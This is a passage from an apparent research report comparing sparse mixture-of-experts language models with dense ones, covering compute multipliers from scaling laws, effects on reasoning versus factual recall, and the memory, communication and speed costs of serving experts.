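All three laws give a multiplier well above 2 for models as sparse as recent ones. But with one expert in 64 active, their estimates range from 5.5 to 20, so differences in sparsity can't be the main reason the estimates disagree.

Tuning is one possible cause. Tian and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and batch size at different budgets and found that sparse models prefer larger batches and slightly lower learning rates than dense ones. They say Krajewski's team used the same settings throughout. If those settings suited the sparse models better, they would have raised the dense models' loss and inflated the multiplier. But to account for the drop from 20 to 5.5, the dense loss would have to be about 0.17 too high, which seems a lot for poor tuning alone.

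The number of training tokens matters too. Abnar and colleagues compared models near their compute-optimal points, while Tian and colleagues deliberately trained theirs on more than three times the optimal number of tokens. Training for Ling-mini-beta went much further, with about 1,170 tokens per active parameter, compared with 164 for its dense counterpart.

Abnar's formula agrees well with the result for this pair, despite the different methods. Given the two models' sizes and token counts, it predicts a loss of 1.98 for the sparse model and 2.00 for the dense one. It also predicts that with a better balance of size and data, the dense model could have reached its loss with about 40% less compute, and the sparse model with about 56% less. If both were compute-optimal, the multiplier would be close to 10 instead of 7. Two studies can therefore report quite different multipliers even when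 they agree on what a given pair of models achieves.

Expert size has a smaller effect. With one expert in 32 active and a budget of 10²² FLOPs, Tian's law gives a multiplier of 5.3 when each expert is as wide as the model and 7.2 when it is a sixth as wide. A comparison that uses the large experts of older designs will therefore understate the gain from current ones. The laws also include different variables. Zhao and colleagues' comparison of MoE scaling laws shows that Krajewski's includes granularity but has no separate term for active parameters, while Abnar's has a term for active parameters but omits granularity.

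All these multipliers compare FLOPs, not time. Krajewski and colleagues include the router's arithmetic, which adds about 10% to the compute of a model with a billion active parameters and very fine-grained experts. When they timed one model with seven million active parameters, splitting each expert into eight gave the best loss for the time spent, while splitting it into 16 slowed routing enough to cancel the benefit.

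If a dense run uses 40% of its chips' peak arithmetic and a sparse run uses 30%, a multiplier of 7 in FLOPs would be about 5.3 in chip-hours. The chip-hour multiplier is the right one for comparing the cost of two runs, and the FLOP multiplier is the right one for working out what a known number of FLOPs can achieve.

### Does the multiplier grow with compute?

Suppose that the dense loss falls as e + k/C^p and the sparse loss as e + m/C^q, with the same floor e. Setting the two equal gives

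multiplier = (k/m)^(1/p) × C^(q/p − 1)

where C is the sparse model's compute. If the exponents are the same, the last factor is 1 and the multiplier is constant. If sparsity raises the exponent, the multiplier grows without limit, and even a small difference matters. An exponent 10% larger makes the multiplier grow by 26% for every tenfold increase in compute, or about threefold over five orders of magnitude.

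The estimates of this growth differ widely:

| Source | Change in the multiplier per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | none, by assumption |
| Krajewski and colleagues | about 7–15% |
| Tian and colleagues, 1 in 32 experts active | 26% |
| Abnar and colleagues, 1 in 8 experts active | 27% |
| Abnar and colleagues, 1 in 32 experts active | 55% |

The range for Krajewski's law reflects its sensitivity to rounding. The paper's headline multipliers, 20 at 10²⁰ FLOPs and 40 at 10²⁵, imply growth of about 15% per tenfold increase in compute. But the losses it lists, combined with its rounded coefficients for dense models, give multipliers of 19 at 2 × 10²⁰ FLOPs and 28 at 5 × 10²⁵, which implies growth of about 7%. At the upper end of that compute range, changing the loss by 0.01 changes the multiplier by nearly a fifth.

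None of these estimates shows the shrinking gains that Clark's team predicted. Tian and colleagues, too, attribute that prediction to the fixed amount of training text.

The case for a constant factor rests on less direct evidence. Ho and colleagues analysed hundreds of published models in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) and found that changes in the scaling exponents had contributed very little to progress. The exponents' fitted rates of change were mostly around 0.001 to 0.01. But when the exponent for compute is about 0.06, as in Krajewski's law, a difference of 0.006 would double the multiplier over about three orders of magnitude of compute. An analysis of many unrelated models could easily miss an effect of that size.

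Theory also gives some support to the constant factor. Zoubeirou a Mayaki derives error bounds for MoE models in which the exponents are the same as for dense models once size is measured in active parameters, so extra experts mainly change the constants. These are worst-case bounds, and he notes that experts which specialise can do better in practice. The blog post *Mixture of Experts* makes the weaker claim that the gain persists as models get larger, which it considers rare among changes to the transformer. It gives no measurements, and a gain that persists could be constant or growing.

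The research group Forethought argues in *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* that the multiplier is larger than 2 and depends strongly on scale. It cites the estimates of 7 at 10²² FLOPs and 20 at 10²⁰. Together, these estimates would suggest that the multiplier falls with compute, so only the trend within each study is evidence that it grows with compute.

The best evidence that the multiplier grows with compute is Ling-mini-beta, whose training budget was about 17 times the largest in the sparsity experiments. For a model with its proportions, Tian's law gives a multiplier of 4.4 at 10²⁰ FLOPs, which is within the range of those experiments, and 6.5 at Ling-mini-beta's budget, close to the measured 7.1. If the multiplier had stayed at 4.4, a dense model with 3.8 billion parameters would have matched Ling-mini-beta, but the dense model that matched it had 6.1 billion. This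 evidence is only one pair of models, from the team that proposed the law.

Under Abnar's formula, the multiplier can grow while the improvement in loss shrinks. Between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOPs, the gap in loss between the dense model and the one with an eighth of its experts active narrows from 0.209 to 0.166. The multiplier still rises from 4.2 to 5.3, because the dense model's loss curve has flattened and each further reduction in loss takes more compute.

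Part of this growth comes from the formula's assumption that each level of sparsity has its own minimum loss. With unlimited parameters and data, the loss would be 1.40 for a dense model and 1.27 for a model with one expert in eight active. Taken literally, the formula implies that no dense model, however large, could match a sufficiently large sparse one. Krajewski and colleagues reject this implication because they think the minimum loss reflects the randomness of the text and shouldn't depend on the architecture. Their reasoning is persuasive for the ideal case of unlimited parameters and data, so the formula's growth rates are unreliable far beyond 10²¹ FLOPs.

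The multiplier is more likely to grow moderately with compute than to stay constant, but the rate is very uncertain. If it kept growing by 26% per tenfold increase in compute, a multiplier of 7 at 10²² FLOPs would be about 14 at 10²⁵. Testing this directly would take a lot of compute, because even with a multiplier of only 7, a dense model matching Trinity Large would need about 8 × 10²⁴ FLOPs to train.

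### The square-root rule

A common shortcut treats a sparse model as equivalent to a dense one whose size is the geometric mean of its total and active parameters:

equivalent dense size = √(N × Nₐ)

If both models train on the same number of tokens, the rule implies a compute multiplier of √(N/Nₐ), the square root of total over active parameters.

For Ling-mini-beta, the rule gives √(17.5 × 0.855), or 3.9 billion parameters. The dense model that matched Ling-mini-beta had 6.1 billion, so the rule was about 37% too low. The rule implies a multiplier of 4.5, but the measured multiplier was 7.1.

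The rule does better on DeepSeekMoE, which has 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters. It gives a dense equivalent of 6.7 billion, and Tian and colleagues describe the model as comparable to a dense one with 7 billion. But this is a weaker test, because "comparable" is a looser standard than equal loss.

The rule leaves out training compute and granularity. It gives multipliers of 2.8 with an eighth of the parameters active and 5.7 with a thirty-second, which fall between the values from Tian's and Abnar's laws at 10²⁰ FLOPs. If the multiplier grows with compute, the rule will increasingly underestimate sparse models at larger budgets. Under the rule, quadrupling the total parameters always doubles the equivalent dense size, whereas Tian's law levels off at very high sparsity.

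For Trinity Large, with 400 billion total and 12 billion active parameters, the rule gives 69 billion. If the rule falls short by the same proportion as for Ling-mini-beta, the true figure is about 109 billion. The rule is therefore useful for a rough guess but too imprecise to rank models whose estimated sizes differ by less than a factor of two.

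## Do inactive parameters help knowledge more than reasoning?

The multipliers in the previous section are based on pretraining loss, which averages over every kind of text. A model can lower its loss by recalling more facts or by reasoning better, so two models with the same loss can differ in ability. Inactive parameters clearly help with recall. They usually help with reasoning too, though often by less. But in one large set of experiments, too many of them lowered mathematics scores. Those models were trained on a fixed and fairly small amount of text, so the result may not carry over to the largest models.

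### What experts can store and what they can't recover

The best-known argument that experts add more knowledge than reasoning comes from Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture of Parrots*. It starts with a simple graph problem. A transformer reads a list of connections between points and must decide whether any point is connected to both the start and the destination. In a one-layer model, attention has to compress everything relevant into one vector before the experts see it. A model that always answers correctly needs

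m × H ≥ c × V / log n

where m is the model's width, H the number of attention heads, V the number of points, n the input length and c a constant. The proof imagines two people, one who knows the start's connections and one who knows the destination's, and counts the bits they must exchange to find a point in common. It makes no assumption about what happens after attention, so no number of experts can recover what the vector has lost.

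A dense model of the same width faces the same limit, and a bigger FFN wouldn't help it either, because the FFN also comes after attention. The dense model has an advantage only when the two have equal total parameters, because it can then put the parameters that the MoE uses for experts into width. It can be about √K times as wide as an MoE with K experts. The proof covers only a single layer and a single pass.

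For memorisation, however, an MoE needs far fewer active parameters than a dense model. Suppose a model has to store arbitrary yes-or-no labels for s random sequences. A dense model needs roughly s parameters, because each parameter holds a limited number of bits. An MoE's router can split the sequences into K groups, so that each expert memorises only its own group. If the model has width m, the active parameters come to about s/K for the expert plus K × m for the router, and this sum is lowest when K = √(s/m). For 100 million sequences and a width of 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, that means about 316 experts and 630,000 active parameters, compared with 100 million in the dense model. The two models have about the same total number of parameters.

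Jelassi and colleagues tested both halves of the argument on 12-layer models. To measure memorisation, they made up phone books of five-letter names and eight-digit numbers and recorded the largest book each model could recall with over 90% accuracy. MoEs did as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters, and one with 42 million active parameters beat a dense model ten times that size. To measure reasoning, they had the models find the shortest path in new graphs with 50 points. Extra experts gave no consistent benefit, and accuracy depended mainly on active parameters.

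The team then trained language models with up to 2.1 billion parameters on about 65 billion tokens. At equal total parameters, the MoEs roughly matched dense models on factual questions but did worse on commonsense and mathematics. Compared with dense models of equal perplexity, however, the MoEs did better on factual questions and about the same on commonsense and mathematics. The general training text included three copies of the benchmarks' training questions, which may have favoured models that memorise well.

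### Scores at equal loss

Abnar and colleagues also compared models from their scaling experiments at equal loss. They gave each model a few worked examples and then a question. On tests of language understanding, commonsense and world knowledge, the loss predicted the score well at every level of sparsity. But on reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD and CoQA, which ask questions about a supplied passage, sparser models did somewhat worse than denser ones with the same loss.

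Stored facts are of little use when the answer is in the passage. The team suggests that the denser models benefit from doing more arithmetic per token, but says this explanation needs further testing. The gap might also shrink at larger training budgets, where the best models have more active parameters.

Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, found a larger gap between task performance and what the loss would predict. They trained 16-layer models similar to Mixtral with three widths (512, 1,024 and 2,048), 8 to 256 experts per layer, and 2 to 16 experts active. Every model in the main experiments trained on the same 125 billion tokens, including 32 billion of mathematics, so adding inactive experts left the training compute almost unchanged.

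As the number of experts grew, the training loss fell and scores improved on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a short description. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and its variant GSM-Plus, scores improved at first and then got worse, even though the loss was still falling. Models with more active parameters could reach a lower loss before their scores on these two benchmarks began to drop, and their best scores were higher.

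The studies disagree about how sparser models compare with denser ones at equal loss:

| Study | Factual knowledge | Commonsense | Reading comprehension | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jelassi and colleagues | better | about the same | not tested | about the same |
| Abnar and colleagues | about the same | about the same | worse | not tested |
| Nakamura and colleagues | about the same | about the same | not tested | worse |

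Some of the disagreement may come from how the teams sort the tests. The table lists HellaSwag under commonsense, as Jelassi's team does, but Abnar's team classes it as language understanding and Nakamura's as memorisation. Jelassi's team may also have missed a decline that appears only in larger or sparser models, because it used at most 64 experts in nearly all its models and always activated two.

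### Too sparse, or too little text?

Nakamura and colleagues found that sparser models did better at mathematics when few parameters were active, but denser models did better when many were.

They explain this partly by the number of training tokens per total parameter. Mathematics scores peaked at around 20 tokens per parameter, while factual recall kept improving as the ratio fell. With 125 billion tokens, a ratio of 20 means about 6 billion total parameters, which in their design is roughly 64 experts at a width of 1,024 but only 16 at a width of 2,048. A wider model therefore reaches the peak with fewer experts, so the move towards denser models could simply result from the fixed amount of text. The main experiments all used the same number of tokens, so they can't separate a limit on tokens per parameter from a limit on total size.

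The team acknowledges that more data could also make sparser models better at reasoning. This matters because large models train on far more text. Trinity Large, for example, was trained on about 43 tokens per total parameter, twice the ratio at the peak.

Training one of the models on a trillion tokens raised its TriviaQA score from 27.9% to 53.5%, but its GSM8K score only from 31.8% to 36.3%. The researchers attribute the small GSM8K gain to a shortage of good mathematical text, since most of the added data was ordinary web text. They ran this test at only one level of sparsity, so they can't tell from it whether the best level changed.

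Programming followed the same pattern as mathematics. On HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, denser models did best once the number of active parameters was large. But the models were trained on the same Python data four times. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* that repetition hurts sparse models more than dense ones.

That study held active parameters and total training tokens fixed and varied how often the text repeated. Performance began to degrade noticeably at four repetitions for MoEs and at about eight for dense models. MoEs still had lower loss than dense models at 16 repetitions, but higher loss at 32. The damage grew with total parameters. Jha and colleagues found that routing settles early in training, so each expert is repeatedly trained on much the same small part of the text. Strong dropout, which randomly switches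 off units during training, reduced the problem enough for MoEs to beat dense models even at 64 repetitions.

### Reinforcement learning and repeated answers

Reasoning models are trained further after pretraining, so Nakamura and colleagues checked whether this would restore the lost mathematics scores. They used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a form of reinforcement learning that generates several answers to each problem and makes the better ones more likely. Training on problems from either the GSM8K or the MATH benchmark raised scores overall, but the models with too many experts still did worse than those at the peak.

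They also tried using more compute on each question by having each model write 128 separate answers and taking the most common one. This also raised scores but did not remove the peak. Activating more experts during testing than during training gave no lasting benefit.

The paper's summary says that neither method changes the trends, but the results in its appendices are less clear. As the number of answers grew, the decline gradually eased with eight active experts but worsened with two. When the team repeated pretraining without GSM8K questions or synthetic problems derived from them, the decline still appeared before reinforcement learning, but the trend changed afterwards. The paper leaves the explanation to future work.

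The tests were also small by the standards of current reasoning models. Reinforcement learning lasted 105 steps, and answers could be at most 1,024 tokens long. Voting over 128 answers adds a lot of computation, but no answer can build on another, so the voting results are weak evidence of how a model would perform when it works on one problem for tens of thousands of tokens.

### Buying computation with tokens

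A model that writes out its reasoning runs the network again for every token, and each pass can use what it has already written. Abnar and colleagues describe this as a way to add FLOPs without adding parameters. In the graph problem, such a model could check the possible middle points one at a time and write down the results, so a single vector would not have to encode all the connections.

For the same compute, a sparse model can make more sequential passes than a dense model with more active parameters, although each pass does less computation. A sparse model with 12 billion active parameters can generate 5,800 tokens with about as much arithmetic as a dense model with 70 billion parameters uses for 1,000, leaving out the context-dependent part of attention.

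There is little direct evidence that this closes the gap. Abnar and colleagues tested chain-of-thought prompting, in which the examples include written reasoning, on GSM8K. They used Alibaba's existing Qwen1.5 models and varied the length of the worked examples to make the answers longer or shorter. Longer answers helped every model, and the one MoE gained more per word than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. But larger dense models also gained more than smaller ones. The 14-billion-parameter model's score rose from about 20% to 70%, and the smallest model's rose from 1% to 5%. The MoE may therefore have gained more simply because it was a better model than dense models with a similar number of active parameters. The team did not run this test on its own models or on the reading tasks where it had found the gap.

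Developers have nonetheless made reasoning models very sparse. Besides Kimi K3, one example is Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which uses 6 billion of its 125 billion parameters per token, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). The success of very sparse models in 2026 is good evidence against a strong reading of the graph theorem, in which a small active path would rule out advanced reasoning. But showing that sparsity doesn't harm reasoning would require comparing these models with denser ones trained on the same data and with the same reinforcement learning.

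### Matched comparisons

A fair test needs two dense models, one with the MoE's active parameter count and one with its total. Wael (2026), in *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, trained both on the same data as an MoE with two of four experts active:

| Model | Best validation loss |
|---|---|
| Dense, same active parameters | 1.6545 |
| MoE | 1.5788 |
| Dense, same total parameters | 1.5608 |

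The MoE closed about four fifths of the gap in loss between the two dense models. All three models had fewer than 25 million parameters, and the study measured only loss.

*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports that a carefully designed MoE can beat a dense model with the same total parameters and training compute. To use the same compute, the MoE must process more tokens. If both models have the same amount of unique text, the MoE must repeat some of that text, which Jha and colleagues found to be a disadvantage.

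*Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi, 2026) provides the most relevant evidence on reasoning. On 14 benchmarks, higher sparsity improved both overall and reasoning scores at all three model sizes. MoEs with 0.3 billion active parameters beat a dense model with 1 billion at equal compute. This is evidence against the idea that extra experts soon stop helping with reasoning, although the models were small.

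The study also varied recurrence, which adds computation without adding parameters. A looped model sends each token through the same block of layers R times. Chen and colleagues describe its effective size as

N_eff = Nₐ + κ₁ m^(−θ) N_loop × (1 − exp(−(R − 1) / (κ₂ m^(−θ))))

where N_loop is the number of parameters in the repeated block, m is the activation ratio, and κ₁, κ₂ and θ are fitted constants. Each extra pass adds less than the one before. In a sparser model the gain is larger and levels off later, because the router can choose different experts on each pass.

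Looping helped reasoning the most. In trillion-token training runs with equal compute, a looped MoE with 1.3 billion total parameters matched the reasoning scores of an ordinary MoE with 2.9 billion. This supports the view that reasoning benefits from more sequential computation, and that sparsity and extra computation work well together.

In DeepSeek's Engram experiments, the plain MoE scored almost twice as high on MATH as the dense model with a similar number of active parameters and the same amount of training data. The MoE was trained on only about ten tokens per total parameter, half the ratio at which Nakamura's mathematics scores peaked, so a less sparse MoE might have scored even higher. Still, the inactive parameters clearly helped with more than factual knowledge.

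### Predicting benchmark scores from loss

If a forecaster fits a curve from loss to benchmark score using dense models and applies it to a very sparse one, the predicted score should be about right or slightly too low for factual recall, but may be too high for mathematics, programming and reading comprehension. The sparse model can still do better on those three tasks than a dense one trained with the same compute, because its loss is lower, but its advantage may be smaller than the curve predicts. A model with a compute multiplier of 7 for loss may therefore have a smaller multiplier for mathematics.

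A benchmark average can hide these differences, as it did for Ling-mini-beta and its dense counterpart. A safer method is to fit each type of task separately, using models of similar sparsity, or to include active parameters and tokens per total parameter alongside the loss.

Training settings and the data mix also change the relation, as sparsity does. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiments, models with the same loss reasoned better if they had trained with a lower learning rate or smaller initial weights. When Jha and colleagues repeated only the code in a mixture of code and web text, the loss on code rose, but the loss on web text stayed about the same unless code made up at least half of the mixture. Below that share, a forecaster who saw only the loss on web text would miss the damage to programming.

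## What do the extra parameters cost in memory, communication and speed?

An expert that a token doesn't use adds no arithmetic for that token, but it still takes up memory, and a chip has to read its weights whenever another token in the batch needs them. Large MoE models also spread their experts over many chips and send each token's vector back and forth between those chips. A FLOP count doesn't include this memory use, the memory reads or the communication, so a sparse model can run much more slowly than its active parameter count suggests. A 2026 study from Amazon predicts that these overheads make the sparsest models a poor choice on a real cluster, even where a scaling law favours them.

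### Storing every expert

At one byte per parameter, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters takes up 1.6 terabytes. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill twenty H100s. The weights take up the same amount of memory whether each token uses 3% of the parameters or all of them.

Training takes more memory. A common set-up needs 16 bytes per parameter: two for the weight, two for its gradient, four for a high-precision copy of the weight, and eight for two running averages that the optimiser keeps. The same model then needs 25.6 terabytes, the memory of 320 H100s, before it processes any text.

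A model that generates text also needs a KV cache, which stores the vectors attention has computed for earlier tokens. With standard attention, the cache holds 2 × layers × width numbers per token. A model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192 would need 2.6 megabytes per token at two bytes per number. Llama 3 70B, a dense model from Meta, shares these vectors between parts of its attention, which Epoch AI says makes the cache eight times smaller. The cache still needs 3.3 gigabytes for a conversation of 10,000 tokens.

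### How many tokens keep a chip busy

A chip reads each weight of a dense layer once per batch, however many tokens share it, so the arithmetic grows with the batch size B while the reading stays the same. For a matrix of W weights at two bytes each:

reading time = 2W / memory bandwidth

arithmetic time = 2WB / peak FLOPs per second

The two are equal when B is the peak divided by the bandwidth. An H100 can do about 989 trillion FLOPs per second at this precision and read 3.35 trillion bytes per second, so B is about 295. Below that, memory reads limit the speed of a dense layer, and above it arithmetic does. Epoch AI gives the same threshold, rounded to 300. The threshold is the same with one-byte weights, because the H100 then reads twice as many weights and does twice as much arithmetic per second.

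In an MoE layer, each expert receives only part of the batch. If the router spreads tokens evenly and picks K of E experts, an expert gets B × K/E tokens. With 8 of 256 experts active, that is one token in 32, so the batch has to be 32 times as large, or about 9,440 tokens, before every expert has its 295. The table shows what happens in such a layer on the way there, if routing is random:

| Tokens in the batch | Share of experts to read | Tokens per expert read | Share of peak arithmetic in use |
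|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1 | 0.3% |
| 64 | 87% | 2.3 | 0.8% |
| 300 | 100% | 9.4 | 3% |
| 9,440 | 100% | 295 | 100% |

When a chip serves a single user, it reads only the active experts from memory, so its speed depends on the number of active parameters. With a few hundred users, it reads every expert but does little computation with each, so its speed depends on the total number of parameters. The number of active parameters matters again once the batch reaches thousands of tokens.

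A batch of 9,440 tokens is easy to reach during prefill, when the model reads a prompt, because it processes all the prompt's tokens together. It is much harder to reach during decoding, when the model generates text, because each user usually contributes one token per pass, so the batch requires 9,440 simultaneous users. If each user had a 3.3-gigabyte cache, the caches would take up 31 terabytes, far more than the weights.

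In *LatentMoE*, Elango, Bhatia and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) work through a similar case for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, which uses 8 of 128 experts, running with 4-bit numbers on the newer GB200 chip. They calculate that each expert needs at least 1,418 tokens before arithmetic becomes the limit, and say that fast services typically supply a few hundred. But they count a full byte for each 4-bit number, which takes up only half a byte. Correcting this lowers the threshold to about 430 tokens, so a fast service falls short by much less than the paper suggests.

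### Sending tokens to their experts

Expert parallelism makes large batches more practical. Each chip stores a few of the experts and its own copy of the attention weights. With 256 experts on 64 chips, each chip holds four experts and runs attention for about 148 users. Together the chips supply the 9,440 tokens, enough for each expert to process 295.

In exchange, the chips have to communicate twice in every MoE layer. They first send each token's vector to the chips that hold its experts, then send the results back. Engineers call this pattern all-to-all because any chip may need to send data to any other.

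In the Qwen3 example, the vector has 4,096 entries, and each entry takes half a byte on the way out and two bytes on the way back. With eight experts, that comes to 82 kilobytes per token per layer. Elango and colleagues compare the time this takes with the time for the arithmetic:

communication time / arithmetic time = 2.5F / (2 × m × bandwidth)

F is the chip's peak FLOPs per second, m is the width of an expert, and the bandwidth is that of the links between chips. With F at 10¹⁶, m at 1,536 and links of 900 gigabytes per second, the ratio is about 9. This is also too high, because the formula counts one matrix per expert and Qwen3's experts have three. The ratio should be about 3, so a chip would still spend most of its time on communication unless it could do arithmetic at the same time.

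The ratio between communication and computation doesn't depend on batch size, so serving more users at once doesn't improve it. Narrower experts make it worse, because a token's vector is just as long but each expert does less computation on it. The fine-grained experts that scaling laws favour therefore need the most communication per unit of computation.

Speed also depends on whether the chips holding the experts are in the same node. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) reports tests at Amazon on Nvidia B200 systems, where eight chips form a node with fast internal links. The network between nodes gives each chip about an eighteenth of that bandwidth. For a model with 5.4 billion active parameters, spreading the experts over 16 chips instead of 8 lowered utilisation because the traffic had to leave the node.

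### Routing in a smaller space

LatentMoE, the design that Elango and colleagues propose, reduces the communication by shortening the vectors. A learned matrix W↓ compresses each token's vector from width d to a smaller width ℓ before the chips exchange it. The experts work entirely at the smaller width, and a second matrix W↑ expands their combined output:

y = x + W↑ Σ gᵢ FFNᵢ(W↓ x) + Σ FFNˢʰᵃʳᵉᵈ(x)

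The router and the shared experts still use the full vector. If ℓ is a quarter of d, each token sends a quarter as much data to each expert, and each expert has a quarter as many weights to read. The design then has four times as many experts, so total parameters stay about the same. A designer can keep these reductions or use them to activate four times as many experts per token.

The team tested both options on a model in which most attention layers give way to Mamba, a cheaper kind of layer for mixing information between tokens. Each version trained on a trillion tokens:

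| | Standard MoE | LatentMoE, savings kept | LatentMoE, savings spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 72.6 billion | 72.8 billion | 72.8 billion |
| Active parameters | 8.1 billion | 5.9 billion | 8.0 billion |
| MMLU | 70.1 | 71.3 | 72.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder questions) | 48.3 | 51.3 | 52.9 |
| Code | 52.0 | 53.1 | 55.1 |
| Mathematics | 78.3 | 77.0 | 80.2 |
| Commonsense | 81.7 | 80.8 | 82.1 |

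The more efficient version did slightly worse in mathematics and commonsense, and the same happened in a 95-billion-parameter model without Mamba layers. The mathematics result fits the evidence in the previous section that active parameters matter more for mathematics than for knowledge, though differences of about a point could be due to chance.

In a 16-billion-parameter model, compression by up to a factor of four did not raise the loss, but greater compression did. At a factor of four, the loss stayed level only when the team added experts to make up for the smaller ones.

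The evidence on speed is more limited. On two H100s, the version that uses its savings was 12% slower than the standard MoE with one request at a time and 6% slower with 128, but slightly faster with 4 and with 64. This is a poor test because the design is meant to reduce traffic among dozens of chips.

For a trillion-parameter model, the team used Nvidia's own simulator, which predicts that a standard MoE of equal accuracy would be 1.24 to 3.46 times slower than LatentMoE. The team estimated from dense models' MMLU scores that LatentMoE is worth 35% more parameters, and added those parameters to the standard model as 19 extra layers. Layers have to run one after another, so adding parameters this way makes the standard model look especially slow.

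Developers have adopted the design anyway. Nvidia uses it in its own model (*Nemotron 3 Super*, 2026), and *Shaping Latent Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) lists Kimi K3 and Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 among the large models that use variants of it. It also notes that Nvidia chose the factor of four by experiment and gave no general rule for setting the two widths together.

### What size of dense model would run at the same speed?

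Epoch AI sums up these costs by asking which dense model would be equally expensive to run. Its example is GPT-4, which it takes to have 1.8 trillion parameters, 120 layers, and 16 experts with two active. OpenAI has never confirmed these dimensions, and Epoch gives no source for them. The answer depends on which cost is the bottleneck:

| Cost | Dense model with the same cost |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 275 billion parameters |
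| Delay from running layers in sequence | 400 billion |
| Communication between chips | 635 billion |
| Reading weights from memory | 1.8 trillion |

In prefill, and in slow decoding with large batches, arithmetic is the bottleneck, so GPT-4 behaves like a dense model with 275 billion parameters.

For fast decoding, however, communication time forces the provider to use small batches. Epoch gives the example of Llama 3.3 70B, a dense model, split over eight H100s. With 300 tokens in the batch, exchanging the FFN results takes about 2.7 milliseconds per pass, on top of about 5 milliseconds of arithmetic. A provider that wants a token every 5 milliseconds has to use a much smaller batch, and then memory reads take longer than the arithmetic.

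For this case, Epoch ignores arithmetic and takes a weighted geometric mean of the other three sizes. Memory reads get half the weight, and delay and communication get a quarter each:

1,800^0.5 × 400^0.25 × 635^0.25 ≈ 950 billion

Epoch also gives a general formula, which divides total parameters by E^0.44 / K^0.63, where E is the number of experts and K the number active. For GPT-4 this gives about 820 billion, which is lower than the worked example's result because the formula assumes fewer layers. Its exponents are correct only if an MoE is as deep as a dense model with K/E of its total parameters, which for GPT-4 is 225 billion. The worked example instead used the assumed 120 layers, which is about the depth of a 400-billion-parameter dense model. Replacing 400 with 225 in the calculation above gives the same result as the formula.

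Both figures are rough. The formula's weights are a judgement about what matters in fast decoding, and they don't apply to long contexts, where attention has the largest effect on speed. The formula also treats each expert as a full-sized FFN, so it needs adjusting for models with hundreds of small experts. Even so, the difference between 275 billion and 950 billion shows that active parameters can be a poor predictor of speed. Epoch concludes that a service's speed is better evidence of a model's total parameters than of its active ones.

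These sizes are for comparing running costs. They don't measure the model's capability, which the square-root rule from the section on compute multipliers is meant to estimate.

### When an MoE wins at equal memory

A developer with little memory could fill it with a dense model, which uses every parameter for every token. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025) found in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* that an MoE is often still the better choice.

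One experiment compared a dense model with 1.1 billion parameters to two MoEs of the same total size, one with two experts and one with four. The MoEs need 36% and 61% fewer FLOPs per token than the dense model, so with the same training compute they could train on about 1.6 and 2.6 times as many tokens. The MoEs had the lower loss once the dense model had trained past its compute-optimal point. They also need less compute at inference, and their KV caches are smaller because they are narrower or have fewer layers.

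The team derived a rule of thumb from their scaling law that an MoE with *n* experts, for *n* up to eight, outperforms a compute-optimal dense model of the same total size if it trains on *n* times as many tokens. For example, a four-expert MoE with 1.1 billion total parameters trained on 32 billion tokens would outperform a dense model of that size trained on 8 billion. The MoE would use about 1.6 times as much training compute, but the team says that MoEs also perform better at equal compute and that it made the rule deliberately cautious.

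The law also gives the best number of experts for three amounts of memory, with two bytes per parameter and room for a cache of 16,000 tokens. One expert means a dense model:

| Training FLOPs | 24 GB (a gaming card) | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10²² | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10²³ | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10²⁴ | 1 | 1 | 16 |

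A larger training budget lowers the best sparsity when total size is fixed, as in Abnar and colleagues' formula. An 80-gigabyte chip holds at most 40 billion parameters at two bytes each. A dense model of that size could train on only 4 billion tokens with 10²¹ FLOPs, but with 10²⁴ FLOPs it could train on 4 trillion tokens, about 100 per parameter.

The experiments stopped at 5 billion total parameters, and the team found that the law fits less well for some heavily overtrained models, which the dense results at the bottom left of the table depend on. The MoEs also used full-sized experts with one active per token. The team expects finer-grained experts to increase the MoEs' advantage, which could shift the boundary in favour of MoEs.

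### The best sparsity for a particular cluster

Sarkar and colleagues asked what happens when the limit is a number of chips and days. Their hardware budget is the chips' peak speed multiplied by the available time, and the model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of it that becomes useful arithmetic. Their method, MOSAIC, treats MFU as a property of each architecture, so a model that uses the chips badly gets fewer training tokens:

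training tokens = hardware budget × MFU / (6 × active parameters)

MOSAIC combines this with a scaling law fitted to about 150 MoE training runs, with up to 79 billion total parameters and 2.7 billion active ones:

L = 8.46/N^0.105 + 88.3/D^0.207 + 0.183/(1 − S)^0.125 + 0.712/((1 − S)^0.557 N^0.170 G^0.951) + 0.313

N is total parameters, D is training tokens, and S is sparsity, measured in parameters. G is the width of a dense FFN divided by the width of an expert. Higher sparsity raises the two terms that contain S, but it also saves compute that can pay for a larger model and more text. The formula gives these results for 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOPs and a G of 4:

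| Sparsity | Best total parameters | Active parameters | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 8 billion | 2.5 billion | 1.702 |
| 90% | 18 billion | 1.8 billion | 1.652 |
| 95% | 30 billion | 1.5 billion | 1.627 |
| 98.5% | 72 billion | 1.1 billion | 1.599 |

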